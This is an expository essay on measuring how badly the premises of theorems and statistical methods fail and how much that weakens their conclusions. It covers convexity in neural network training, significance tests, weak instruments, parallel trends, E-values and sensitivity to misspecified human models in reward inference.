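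Two related numbers give a stronger theorem. Let $d_t = x_t - y$. Suppose that $\langle g_t, d_t \rangle$ is always at least $\mu \|d_t\|^2$ and that the gradient is never longer than $L\|d_t\|$. If $\eta = \mu/L^2$, then by expanding the squared distance to $y$ and substituting both bounds, we find that every step multiplies it by at most $1 - \mu^2/L^2$. If $\mu/L$ is 0.1, the squared distance shrinks by at least 1% per step. Measuring $\mu$ and $L$ again requires the final weights.

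Other researchers found an exception to this pattern in a three-layer LSTM, an older kind of language model. During the first part of training, the gradient pointed the wrong way relative to the final weights. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, similarly find that deep learning becomes weakly convex after a short initial period, and that an upper bound from theory can then predict the loss.

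A single ratio for a whole run can hide a change like this, because steps with a high loss count for more in the sums. For example, suppose that in the first 10 steps of a 100-step run the excess loss is 4 and the ratio is −0.5, and in the other 90 the excess loss is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.2. The ratio for the whole run is (−20 + 54)/(40 + 45), or 0.4. If someone applied the theorem only from step 11 onward, non-convexity would not weaken the result, though they would have to measure $D$ from that step. Reporting the ratio separately for early and late training would take almost no extra work.

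Theorists who need a particular pattern of convexity can check for it. *A Convexity-dependent Two-Phase Training Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a training method that relies on a premise about where the loss is typically convex, and tests that premise on several architectures, mainly a Transformer and simplified versions of it. The paper calls such a check crucial but says limited resources rule out an extensive survey. How far results from a few architectures apply to others is a separate question.

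### The edge of stability and what replaced constant smoothness

Tran and colleagues found that smoothness values rise as the learning rate falls. Cohen and others had described a closely related effect in 2021, when they trained networks with gradient descent on the full dataset. They measured the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. Under the usual theory, an engineer finds the largest curvature $L$ and then picks a learning rate below $2/L$. A loss with one weight and curvature $\lambda$ shows where that limit comes from. Each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so a step overshoots but ends 10% closer if $\eta\lambda$ is 1.9, and ends 10% further away if it is 2.1.

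In the networks, the sharpness rose during training until it reached about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. That is about 200 for a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, and about 2,000 for 0.001. Cohen and others called this regime the edge of stability. The loss no longer fell at every step, but it kept falling over longer stretches. So $L$ depends partly on the $\eta$ an engineer chooses, and she can't look it up beforehand as a fixed property of the network. A smaller learning rate may just let the sharpness climb higher.

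Sharpness takes a lot of computation to measure in large models. Tran and colleagues repeated some of the 2021 experiments on two small networks and found that their own smoothness measures, which need only gradients, tracked sharpness very closely. These measures are therefore a promising proxy for sharpness in language models, although nobody can check the match directly in models too large for sharpness to be computed.

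One replacement for constant smoothness was already available by then. In 2019 Zhang and others had proposed a condition that lets the curvature grow with the gradient:

$$\|\nabla^2 F(x)\| \le L_0 + L_1 \|\nabla F(x)\|$$

The left side is the size of the curvature at $x$. Setting $L_1$ to zero gives back ordinary smoothness. The function $e^x$ is not smooth in the ordinary sense, because its curvature has no upper limit and so no constant $L$ works. It does meet this condition everywhere with $L_0 = 0$ and $L_1 = 1$, because its curvature always equals its slope. The condition suggests taking smaller steps relative to the gradient where the gradient is large, which engineers already did by clipping large gradients.

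*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) gives each layer of a network its own pair of constants. This suits Muon, a recent optimiser that updates each layer's weights as a matrix instead of treating all the network's weights as one long list. Shulgin fitted the constants along training runs of NanoGPT, a small GPT-style language model. The fitted curves followed the measured smoothness better than a constant did, and smoothness varied a lot between layers. A single global constant has to cover the worst layer, which makes the convergence guarantee needlessly weak for the others, so Shulgin's guarantees use the separate constants.

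This is good evidence that layers differ, but weaker evidence for the exact form of the condition. A model with two constants includes the one-constant model as a special case, so it can fit the same data at least as well. The evidence would be more convincing if constants fitted on one run predicted the smoothness of another run with a different learning rate. That would be a demanding test, because the measured curvature depends on the learning rate but neither constant does. Tran and colleagues also point out that proofs from the 2019 condition use the same inner-product argument as the older ones, so a better description of curvature doesn't by itself explain the positive update correlations.

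Another way to judge a refined premise is to test whether the measured quantity predicts which optimiser will do well. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) measures smoothness in a way that depends on the choice of coordinates, as Adam does. It also runs Adam after rotating the coordinates, which keeps the shape of the loss the same but changes which combinations of weights Adam scales separately. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, ordinary Adam trained faster than the rotated version, and the smoothness measurements matched this ranking. The measurement is practical because the number of curvature calculations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights.

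## Why a pass or fail test is not enough

Tran and colleagues turned yes-or-no premises into numbers. In applied statistics, researchers more often check a premise with a significance test, which gives only a pass or fail. Psychologists, medical researchers and economists have relied on such results for decades, and others have since found out how they go wrong.

### Testing whether data are Normal

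Many statistical methods assume that a model's errors follow a Normal distribution. Researchers often check this with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which compares the shape of a sample with the bell curve and produces a p-value. The p-value is the probability of getting a sample at least this far from Normal if the population were exactly Normal. By convention, researchers reject the premise if p is below .05 and otherwise proceed as if it held.

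In *Assumption-checking rather than (just) testing*, Shatz (2023) generated three samples with the same settings, chosen to give a roughly Normal distribution with some random noise. The samples had 50, 500 and 5,000 observations, and the larger ones were closer to Normal. But the p-values fell as the samples grew, from .253 to .044 to below .001, so under this convention only the smallest and least Normal sample passed.

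Shatz calls the two failures false positives, which is a little harsh. If the data were exactly Normal, the test would reject about 5% of samples at any of these sizes. These data were only roughly Normal, so the test may well have detected a real deviation in the largest sample. But the deviation was too small to matter, and the p-value did not show that.

A small sample, by contrast, can pass even when it departs substantially from the bell curve. Shatz also generated three such samples of 30 observations, one noisy, one lopsided and one with two peaks. All three passed, with p-values of .157, .105 and .094. With 3,000 observations, the same three kinds of departure all gave p-values below .001, so the test detected them but didn't show which kind each one was.

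The message filter would run into both problems. Suppose its operator compares the share of messages about billing in the test set and in deployment. If the shares are 10.0% and 10.2%, with a million messages in each sample, a standard test gives a p-value of about .000003, and the premise of identical distributions fails. If the shares are 10% and 20%, with 50 messages in each sample, the difference is fifty times as large, but the p-value is about .16 and the premise passes.

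An effect size is more useful than a pass or fail result. One of Shatz's examples is Poisson regression, which models counts, such as the number of errors in a text, and assumes that their variance equals their mean. In a simulation with 150,000 observations, a test of this premise gave p below .001, but the ratio of observed to expected variance was 0.98, so the violation was real but tiny. The ratio also gives the direction of the violation, which matters because too much variance makes confidence intervals too narrow and too little makes them too wide.

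A check can also fail because its own premises don't hold. The Breusch–Pagan test, which is used to detect errors whose spread changes across the data, assumes that the errors are Normal. Shatz gives an example with 100 observations in which the spread plainly changes but the test returns p = .160, partly because the errors aren't Normal.

Shatz recommends that researchers keep using tests but combine them with plots and effect sizes. The paper's ten recommendations also include explaining the reasoning behind each check and sharing the code and plots. Researchers should judge a violation by its type, its severity and its effect on the particular analysis. Since people see patterns in random noise, Shatz suggests hiding the plot of the real data among plots of simulated data that have no violation. If colleagues can't pick out the real one, the violation probably isn't substantial.

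Researchers can also turn an effect size into a pass or fail test by applying a cutoff. For example, the variance inflation factor measures how much the overlap between predictors inflates the uncertainty of a regression estimate, and researchers often call the overlap severe above some value such as 4. A study with a factor of 3.99 then passes while one with 4.01 fails, even though the two are almost the same.

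### When the check chooses the analysis

In preliminary testing, a researcher uses the result of the check to choose what to do next. Suppose she wants to compare two groups' averages. If both samples pass a Shapiro–Wilk test, she uses Student's t test, which assumes Normal data. If either fails, she uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which works with ranks and doesn't need that premise. She sets both comparison tests so that, when there is no difference, they find one at most 5% of the time.

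Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012) simulated this procedure in *To test or not to test*. They drew pairs of samples from a single exponential distribution, which is strongly lopsided, so any difference that the t test found between the two was an error. They kept drawing until 10,000 pairs had passed the normality check, and then ran the t test on those pairs. These are the results for samples of 30:

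| A sample passes the normality check if | False positives from the t test |
|---|---|
| No check | 4.7% |
| p is above .005 | 10.8% |
| p is above .01 | 11.2% |
| p is above .05 | 15.3% |
| p is above .10 | 17.0% |

Without a check for Normality, the t test worked as intended even though its premise was false. The error rate more than doubled when the researchers kept only samples that passed the check, and rose further as the check became harder to pass. A sample from a lopsided population looks Normal only by luck, so the check selects samples that don't represent the population. In a variant that pooled both samples for a single check, the error rate after a pass reached 70.9% at the same sample size.

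But Rochon and colleagues also measured the error rate of the whole procedure, including the pairs that failed the check and went on to the U test. It stayed between 4.7% and 5.6% in every case they tried. Where the t test does badly after a pass, the check usually detects the violation, so few pairs reach the t test. They conclude that preliminary testing is formally incorrect, but in practice it seemed to do little harm in these cases and was at worst unnecessary.

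That reassurance doesn't extend to every check. In *A note on preliminary tests of equality of variances*, Zimmerman (2004) simulated a check of whether two groups have the same spread, followed by either Student's t test or Welch's version, which allows the spreads to differ. When the groups differed in both spread and size, this procedure failed to control the overall error rate and usually made it worse. The distortion was greater when the spreads differed only slightly. Welch's test was also less reliable when it was used only after the check had found unequal spreads. Zimmerman advises skipping the check and using Welch's test whenever the groups differ in size. A developer with a choice of theorems could similarly rely on one that doesn't need the doubtful premise, if its guarantee is strong enough.

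The overall error rate averages over everyone who follows the procedure, whatever result they get, so even when it is acceptable, it may be the wrong rate for a reader. If researchers shelve the studies that fail the check, readers see only the studies that pass, and the error rates in the table apply to those. A developer could also try several sets of messages until one looked enough like the test set. Rochon and colleagues consider it unlikely that researchers would keep collecting data until a check passed, but redrawing a sample is much cheaper for a software company than for a hospital.

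### Instrument strength and the rule of 10

Economists routinely report a number for one of their premises. To estimate how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings, they can't just compare people with more and less schooling, because those who stay longer may differ in other ways, such as ability, that also affect pay. They can instead use an instrumental variable, or instrument, which changes schooling but affects earnings only through schooling. In a 1991 study, Angrist and Krueger used people's quarter of birth. American children born later in the year start school younger, so compulsory attendance laws keep them there longer.

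The estimate is the difference in earnings divided by the difference in schooling. If people born late in the year have 0.1 more years of schooling on average and earn 1% more, the estimate is a 10% gain per year of schooling. The two premises are that the instrument, birth date, is relevant, meaning that it changes schooling, and that it is connected to earnings only through schooling. If the instrument barely changes schooling, the calculation divides by a number close to zero. Suppose the true difference in schooling is 0.01 years and the sampling error is about 0.02. The measured difference could easily be 0.03 or −0.01, and the same 1% would then give an estimated gain of 33% or loss of 100% per year of schooling.

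A method's output may not show that a premise has failed. Angrist and Kolesár (2021) recall in *One Instrument to Rule Them All* that other researchers replaced the real birth quarters with random ones in a version of the 1991 analysis with 180 instruments, and got much the same estimates and standard errors.

The F statistic from the first stage, the regression of schooling on the instrument, measures relevance. With a single instrument, F is the squared ratio of the estimated effect on schooling to its standard error, so an effect of 0.1 years with a standard error of 0.025 gives an F of 16. F grows with the sample size, as the evidence against normality does, but here that is appropriate, because the reliability of the division depends on how large the denominator is compared with its sampling error, which F measures. F does not measure whether the other premise holds.

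*Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) explains that, under a rule of thumb Staiger and Stock suggested in 1997, an F statistic below 10 means that the instruments are weak, so the usual estimate is biased and its confidence intervals are unreliable. Stock and others later published a table of cutoffs for different numbers of instruments, chosen to limit the relative bias to 10%, but *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Data with Instrumental Variables* (2026) still describes the rule of 10 as widely used. According to *Inferring Treatment Effects After Testing Instrument Strength in Linear Models* (2020), analysts also use the rule as a preliminary test. They typically declare the instruments acceptable when F is at least 10, and may switch to a more robust method when it isn't.

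Passing the rule doesn't guarantee what many researchers think it does. In *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2021) consider studies with one instrument and the usual 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Whether the interval has 95% coverage depends on the strength of the instrument. The cutoffs for F depend on whether F means the value in the sample or its expected value over many samples. The table combines figures from the paper and its *Supplementary Material for "Valid t-ratio Inference for IV"*.

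| Condition | Confidence level guaranteed for the usual interval |
|---|---|
| Expected F of at least 6.88 | 90% |
| Observed F above 16.38 | 85% |
| Expected F of at least 142.6 | 95% |
| Observed F above 104.7 | 95% |

The second row's guarantee is weaker than the first's, despite its higher F threshold, because a sample can overstate the instrument's strength. An observed F above 16.38 is good evidence that the expected F is at least 6.88, but there is up to a 5% chance of such a result when the expected F is lower. Adding this to the 10% error rate in the first row gives an error rate of up to 15%, which leaves 85%. The guarantees for observed values also require the researcher to commit in advance to reporting that any effect is possible if F falls short of the threshold.

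Lee and colleagues don't propose 104.7 as a new rule. They replace the cutoff with a curve that lengthens the interval as F falls.

| Observed F | Multiply the standard error by |
|---|---|
| 104.7 or more | 1 |
| 49.5 | 1.10 |
| 20.7 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.75 |
| 5.0 | 3.50 |
| 3.84 or less | No finite interval |

A study with an F of 9.9 now gets nearly the same treatment as one with 10.1. Readers can also use the curve to correct old papers without the original data, if the papers reported F or the figures needed to compute it. Lee and colleagues applied it to 61 papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2013 and 2019. About a quarter of the results that had passed the rule of 10 and looked statistically significant were no longer significant.

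Angrist and Kolesár think this is too pessimistic for most studies with one instrument. The damage from a weak instrument also depends on the correlation between the errors in the schooling equation and those in the earnings equation, which they call endogeneity. It is high when hidden differences between people strongly affect both schooling and earnings. Lee and colleagues protect against the worst case, a correlation of 1. Angrist and Kolesár calculate that if the size of the correlation is below 0.76, the actual error rate of the usual test, nominally 5%, never exceeds 10%, however weak the instrument. In three well-known applications, including the schooling study, the estimated correlation never exceeded 0.47.

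They argue that such modest values are typical because real effects have plausible limits. If schooling raises earnings by no more than double what the simple comparison suggests, the correlation in the schooling study can't be above about 0.41. The correlation reaches a dangerous level only if the true effect is around three times the simple estimate. The dispute is therefore about whether a researcher may use her knowledge of the subject to rule out the worst case. Without such knowledge, the wider intervals of Lee and colleagues are the safe choice, though they are 42% longer than usual when F is 16. Either way, F alone doesn't determine how much a weak instrument harms the conclusion.

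The two papers agree that people misuse the cutoff. Angrist and Kolesár find it hard to object to reporting F, but they show that keeping only results above a cutoff generally makes bias worse. When a weak instrument gets a high F by luck, it tends to be in a sample where the instrument happens to correlate with the hidden differences it was supposed to avoid. They found it harmless, however, to keep only results where the instrument's estimated effect on schooling has the expected sign. This roughly halves the median bias and barely affects the confidence intervals.

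If researchers dropped results that fell short, published F statistics would tend to cluster just above 10, but a high pass rate alone doesn't show such clustering. When Lee and colleagues gave each paper equal weight, 83% of the results in their sample had an F of at least 10, but the median was about 46, so many of the instruments cleared the cutoff easily. They point instead to *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, by Andrews, Stock and Sun, which shows that dropping results below a threshold can severely distort inference.

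Statisticians developed the F test for a fixed number of instruments. *The First-stage F Test with Many Weak Instruments* (Huang, Wang and Yao, 2023) shows that the test's error rates are wrong when there are many weak instruments, and gives a corrected version.

### Trends that only look parallel

Difference-in-differences is another common method in economics. Suppose one state introduces a hiring subsidy and its neighbour doesn't. If employment then rises by 8,000 in the first state and by 5,000 in the second, the estimated effect is 3,000 jobs. The premise, which economists call parallel trends, is that both states would have gained the same number of jobs without the subsidy. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers test whether the trends were parallel in earlier years and usually go ahead if they find no significant difference.

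*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reviews the problems with this test, drawing partly on a study by Roth from the same year. Parallel trends in the past don't guarantee parallel trends later. The test can also miss a difference in trends that is large enough to matter. Suppose the gap between the states grows steadily for unrelated reasons, and the yearly growth is 1.5 times the standard error of the comparison before the subsidy. A test at the 5% level will miss it about 68% of the time. After the subsidy starts, the same growth will look like an effect of the subsidy.

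Roth also points out that the studies that pass can be worse than average. Suppose the subsidy has no effect, and the true gap is 0 jobs in the first year, 1,000 in the second and 2,000 in the third, with the subsidy starting just before the third. Accurate data would show the gap growing before the subsidy and give a false effect of 1,000 jobs. If a survey error makes the second year's gap look like 200, the earlier trend looks nearly flat, so the study passes, but the estimated effect rises to 1,800. The same error hides the violation and inflates the estimate because both comparisons use the second year as their baseline.

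*Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) analyzes this more generally. If the trends are parallel, keeping only the studies that pass causes no bias. If they aren't, which is the problem the test was meant to catch, the samples that pass tend to give particularly bad estimates.

*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) proposes a test that can avoid this problem by using only observations from before treatment or from untreated groups. When the errors are uncorrelated and equally variable, passing this test doesn't distort the later estimate. The test can still miss a violation.

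### Equivalence tests

An ordinary test presumes that the premise holds until the data show otherwise, so a premise tested on very little data nearly always passes. An equivalence test reverses this presumption. The researcher first states the largest violation she considers negligible, and the premise passes only if the data rule out anything larger.

Suppose the message filter's operator can accept a difference of 2 percentage points in the share of billing messages. One standard way to run an equivalence test at the 5% level is to check whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that tolerance.

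| Share in test set and deployment | Messages in each | Ordinary test | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0% and 10.2% | 1,000,000 | Fail | 0.1 to 0.3 points | Pass |
| 10% and 20% | 50 | Pass | −1.6 to 21.6 points | Fail |

Both verdicts change, and the new ones are more sensible. Failing the second test means only that 50 messages are too few to show that the messages haven't changed.

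*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) develops equivalence tests for parallel trends and applies them to data from a 2004 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky. The result casts doubt on the effects reported in that study, because differences in trend too small for the usual tests to detect could have produced them.

An equivalence test still gives a pass or fail result, and someone has to choose the tolerance. Two points might be harmless for one filter and ruinous for another, so the choice should depend on how much the theorem's conclusion weakens at that distance. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) also uses the size of the measured violation to help set the width of a confidence interval. Researchers fix an acceptable violation in advance and get the interval if they pass. In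 large samples, the interval remains valid even for studies selected because they passed. This requires a new premise, that the later violation is no worse than the earlier one when the earlier one is acceptable, and data from the earlier years can't test it.

### Consequences for a premise report

A premise report should therefore give the degree to which a premise holds as a number with its uncertainty. A single F statistic can be a poor guide to an instrument's strength. An instrument with an expected F of 10 will have an observed F between about 1 and 25 in 95% of samples, and will clear the cutoff of 10 about 44% of the time. Likewise, a convexity ratio of 0.6 from one training run is much less informative than ratios from ten runs with different random starting points.

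Researchers should also choose the measure before they see the results. Someone measuring convexity can choose the reference point, the stretch of training and the way to average over batches. If she tries many combinations and reports the best result, that number partly reflects how many she tried. Similarly, a developer can protect the filter's guarantee by measuring drift on messages not used to compute the 1% ceiling. Rochon and colleagues likewise recommend supporting a premise with evidence from outside the data being analysed, such as earlier trials or pilot studies.

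Finally, researchers should publish unfavorable measurements too. Suppose that the convexity ratio for some kind of network is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that people publish only ratios above 0.5. About 16% of runs qualify, and their average ratio is 0.55. An engineer who relied on the published figures would expect the theorem's bound to be 1.8 times as large as in the convex case, but for a typical run it is 2.5 times as large.

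## How much a violation changes the conclusion

Once the operator of the message filter has measured how far her messages have drifted from the test set, she needs only one inequality to work out how the drift affects her guarantee.

### Drift and the 1% ceiling

The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event:

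$$d = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The distance $d$ between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. When outcomes fall into categories, $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. Suppose 10% of test messages are about billing, 30% about deliveries and 60% about other things, and the shares in deployment are 12%, 30% and 58%. The differences add up to 4 percentage points, so $d$ is 0.02. The distance between the distributions of the messages themselves is at least 0.02, and may be larger because the wording within each topic may have changed too.

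Let $P$ be the distribution of test messages together with their correct labels, and $Q$ the corresponding distribution in deployment. "The filter gets this message wrong" is an event, so its probability under $Q$ differs from its probability under $P$ by at most $d$. The probability under $P$ is at most 0.01, so the error rate in deployment is at most $0.01 + d$. If the operator tolerates 5% errors, the breakdown value is 0.04.

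| Distance $d$ | Guaranteed ceiling on errors | Within the 5% tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Yes |
| 0.02 | 3% | Yes |
| 0.04 | 5% | Just |
| 0.10 | 11% | No |

At a distance of 0.10, the filter's error rate may still be only 1%. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which all the drift consists of messages the filter gets wrong. If half of all messages adopt a harmless new layout, $d$ becomes 0.5 and the ceiling rises to 51%. If one message in a thousand adopts a wording that always gets past the filter, the ceiling rises only to 1.1%.

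A different analysis of the same drift can give a different answer. Suppose billing messages double from 10% to 20% and everything else shrinks in proportion. Then $d$ is 0.10, which is too large to guarantee an error rate within the tolerance. But if the operator also knows that the mix of messages and correct labels within each topic has not changed, then no kind of message has become more than twice as common, and the error rate has at most doubled, to 2%. Measured this way, the breakdown value is a fivefold increase in how common any kind of message is. The better guarantee depends on an extra premise, which the operator would also have to check.

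The ceiling on errors rises gradually with $d$, like the convergence bound that grew by a factor of $1/K$, because each error counts only as 1. Suppose the company instead wants a limit on the average cost of the filter's mistakes. If no mistake costs more than $M$ dollars, drift adds at most $M d$ to the average. If the cost of a mistake has no upper limit, even a tiny $d$ can raise the average by any amount, so the limit fails with any drift.

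The economics paper *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) models a learning agent who explains her experience by blaming either herself or her circumstances. An arbitrarily small error in her model of the world can change the beliefs she eventually settles on, even though it leaves the best-fitting parameter values the same.

### The E-value

Researchers who study cause and effect outside the laboratory have several standard ways to compute breakdown values. Suppose people who work with a certain chemical get a disease twice as often as other people, a risk ratio of 2. Concluding that the chemical causes the extra disease requires the premise that there is no unmeasured confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the exposure and the disease. Smoking would be one if smokers were more likely to take these jobs.

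Let $a$ be the risk ratio linking the exposure to the confounder, and $b$ the risk ratio linking the confounder to the disease. Ding and VanderWeele showed in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) that the confounder can inflate the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

$$\frac{ab}{a + b - 1}$$

To get a single number, set both associations equal to $x$ and find the value at which the confounder could account for the whole observed ratio $RR$. This requires $x^2/(2x-1) = RR$, and solving for $x$ gives the E-value:

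$$\text{E-value} = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR - 1)}$$

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 3.41. A confounder linked to both the exposure and the disease by risk ratios of 3.41 could explain away the result, but not if both links were weaker. According to *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018), the E-value is 2.36 for a risk ratio of 1.5 and 1.43 for a risk ratio of 1.1.

### Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value

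Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value does a similar job for linear regression. It measures a confounder's strength by partial $R^2$, the share of the remaining variation that the confounder explains once the regression has accounted for the measured variables. The confounder has one partial $R^2$ with the treatment and another with the outcome. As with the E-value, the calculation sets the two equal and finds the smallest value that would bring the estimated effect down to zero:

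$$RV = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right)$$

Here $f$ is the absolute value of the estimate's t-statistic divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients). With a t-statistic of 4 and 400 degrees of freedom, $f$ is 0.2 and the robustness value is about 18%. This means that a confounder that explained about 18% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome would reduce the estimate to zero.

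Cinelli and Hazlett also consider the extreme case of a confounder that explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. In this example, it would need to explain only 3.8% of the remaining variation in the treatment. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) notes that they recommend routinely reporting both figures beside regression estimates.

*Long Story Short* (2021) applies a generalised version of the robustness value to price elasticity, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. Here the robustness value is the amount of confounding needed before the data could no longer rule out either no response or a very strong one. At the 5% confidence level, it was about 2% in one statistical model and 1% in a more flexible one. The paper concludes that a plausible confounder, the variation in people's true income that the data don't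 capture, could overturn the results.

### Rambachan and Roth's bounds for parallel trends

Difference-in-differences studies rely on the premise that two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace it with a limit on how far the trends may diverge afterwards, given how far they diverged before. Let $u_t$ be the change in the gap between the groups during year $t$ that the policy did not cause, and let $B$ be the size of the largest yearly change before the policy. One version of their limit is

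$$|u_t| \le \bar{M} B \quad \text{for every year } t \text{ after the policy starts}$$

If $\bar{M}$ is 2, for example, the gap may drift in any one year by up to twice its largest earlier change. Setting $\bar{M}$ to 0 requires exactly parallel trends.

Suppose the hiring subsidy has an estimated effect of 3,000 jobs after one year, and the largest earlier change in the gap was 1,000 jobs. Ignoring sampling error, the true effect is between 2,000 and 4,000 jobs if $\bar{M}$ is 1, and the breakdown value is 3. If the 3,000 jobs are instead the estimate after two years, the breakdown value is only 1.5, because the gap has had twice as long to change.

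In 2014, some American states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Mendez (2026) uses this expansion as a teaching example in *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?*. *Sensitivity Analysis for Parallel Trends in Difference-in-Differences Using honestdid in Stata* describes the data, which cover low-income adults without children from 2008 to 2015, in 22 states that expanded the programme in 2014 and 16 that never did. The estimated effect is a rise of 6.18 percentage points in insurance coverage, and the breakdown value of $\bar{M}$ lies between 1.5 and 2. The conclusion that coverage rose would still hold if violations after the expansion were up to 1.5 times as large as the worst one before it.

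This scale has an advantage over the E-value because its unit is a violation that someone has measured. Moderndid's software guide, *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis*, describes 1 as a natural benchmark when the causes of divergence are similar before and after the policy. If they aren't, for example because a recession hits just as the policy starts, the earlier years are a poor basis for judging the later ones. For a trend that drifts steadily, the guide suggests instead limiting how sharply the trend can bend. Mendez finds a breakdown value between 0.015 and 0.02 for that limit, but this value can't be compared directly with the values of $\bar{M}$.

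### Masten and Poirier's breakdown frontier

When two premises can fail together, each one's breakdown value depends on how badly the other fails. Suppose that a share $m$ of the filter's test labels are wrong, so the true error rate on the test distribution could be as high as $0.01 + m$. The ceiling in deployment is then $0.01 + m + d$, and the 5% conclusion holds only if

$$d \le 0.04 - m$$

Each violation has a breakdown value of 0.04 when it is the only one. If 3% of the labels are wrong and the drift is 0.02, both violations are below that value, but the ceiling is 6%.

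The line $d = 0.04 - m$ is an example of what Masten and Poirier call a breakdown frontier in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017). For each size of violation of one premise, the frontier gives the largest violation of the other at which the conclusion still follows. The E-value is one point on such a frontier. For a risk ratio of 2, the confounders just strong enough to explain away the result lie on the curve

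$$b = \frac{2(a-1)}{a-2}$$

This curve passes through the point where both associations are 3.41, and also through $a = 2.5$ and $b = 6$. So a researcher who knows that one association is strong should use the curve instead of the E-value.

Masten and Poirier estimate the frontier from data, so their estimate has sampling error. They draw a confidence band only on the lower side because they want to find combinations of violations under which the conclusion still holds. In about 95% of samples, the conclusion holds at every combination below a 95% band.

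Limiting a second violation can greatly change the breakdown value. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) measures the influence of omitted variables as a percentage of the influence of the observed ones. For an outcome about cutting spending on the poor, the breakdown value is about 3% if omitted variables can affect the outcome by any amount, and 54% if their effect on the outcome is restricted.

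### A breakdown value without a benchmark

The E-value depends only on the risk ratio. A study that adjusted for twenty confounders and one that adjusted for none have the same E-value if they report the same risk ratio, although hidden confounding is a much greater danger in the second. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, warn that a number anyone can calculate automatically may become an excuse not to think seriously about confounding.

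The same three researchers then surveyed how people used E-values. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* covers 516 E-values from 87 papers. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding was likely to threaten any of their main findings, and seven of those named a possible confounder.

In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept much of this criticism. They deliberately give no cutoff for a large E-value, because that depends on the exposure, the outcome and the confounders already measured. They ask researchers to name likely unmeasured confounders and to compare the E-value with the associations of measured variables, or with those found in earlier studies that measured the missing confounder. They also ask for an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. That value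 was 1 in at least a quarter of the papers whose researchers thought confounding unlikely to matter, which means that the interval included no effect even without any unmeasured confounding.

Their main defence is that the alternative is often worse. Of 69 comparison papers without E-values from the same journals, 52 apparently didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. VanderWeele and Mathur suspect that authors also omit small E-values, and want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis. This seems right to me as a reporting rule, but requiring only the E-value would not answer the critics' main objection.

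The recent study *Progression-free survival outcomes of PARP inhibitors in ovarian cancer* reports an E-value of 3.513 for its finding that a treatment's benefit varied with how vulnerable patients' organs were. It names two possible confounders, doctors' prescribing preferences and patients' general fitness, and says both could be fairly strongly linked to treatment and survival. To judge the finding, readers need to know whether those links are nearer 1.5 or 4.

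The filter's operator needs both the breakdown value and the measured drift. She can't tell from a breakdown value of 0.04 alone whether she can rely on the filter, because the drift might be 0.02 in the support channel and 0.10 in a children's game. She can't tell from a measured drift of 0.02 alone either. At that drift, this filter's error rate has a ceiling of 3%, but a filter that erred on 4% of test messages has a breakdown value of 0.01 and a ceiling of 6%.

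The measured drift and the breakdown value must also be on the same scale. Suppose the breakdown value is a total variation distance $d$ of 0.04, but an engineer has measured drift by KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so any KL divergence up to 0.0032 keeps $d$ within 0.04. Even on the same scale, if a measured drift of 0.02 has an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.05, the range includes the breakdown value, so she can't yet claim the 5% ceiling.

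For hidden confounders, the second number is still hard to find. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes proposals to compare unobserved variables with observed ones, but lists the use of such knowledge among the field's open problems. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that researchers can still struggle to reason about the values of sensitivity parameters, and that observed variables may not be a good guide to unobserved ones.

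### Inferring goals from behaviour

Alignment researchers have studied the effect of violations most closely in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The inference needs a model of how people act on their goals, commonly Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. Real people depart from this model in many ways. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that using the wrong model of a person damaged the inference far more than the person's irrationality did.

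*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is for tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. However small the allowed error in the human model, there is a possible human who fits within it and whose most likely actions are exactly those observed, but whose reward parameters the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

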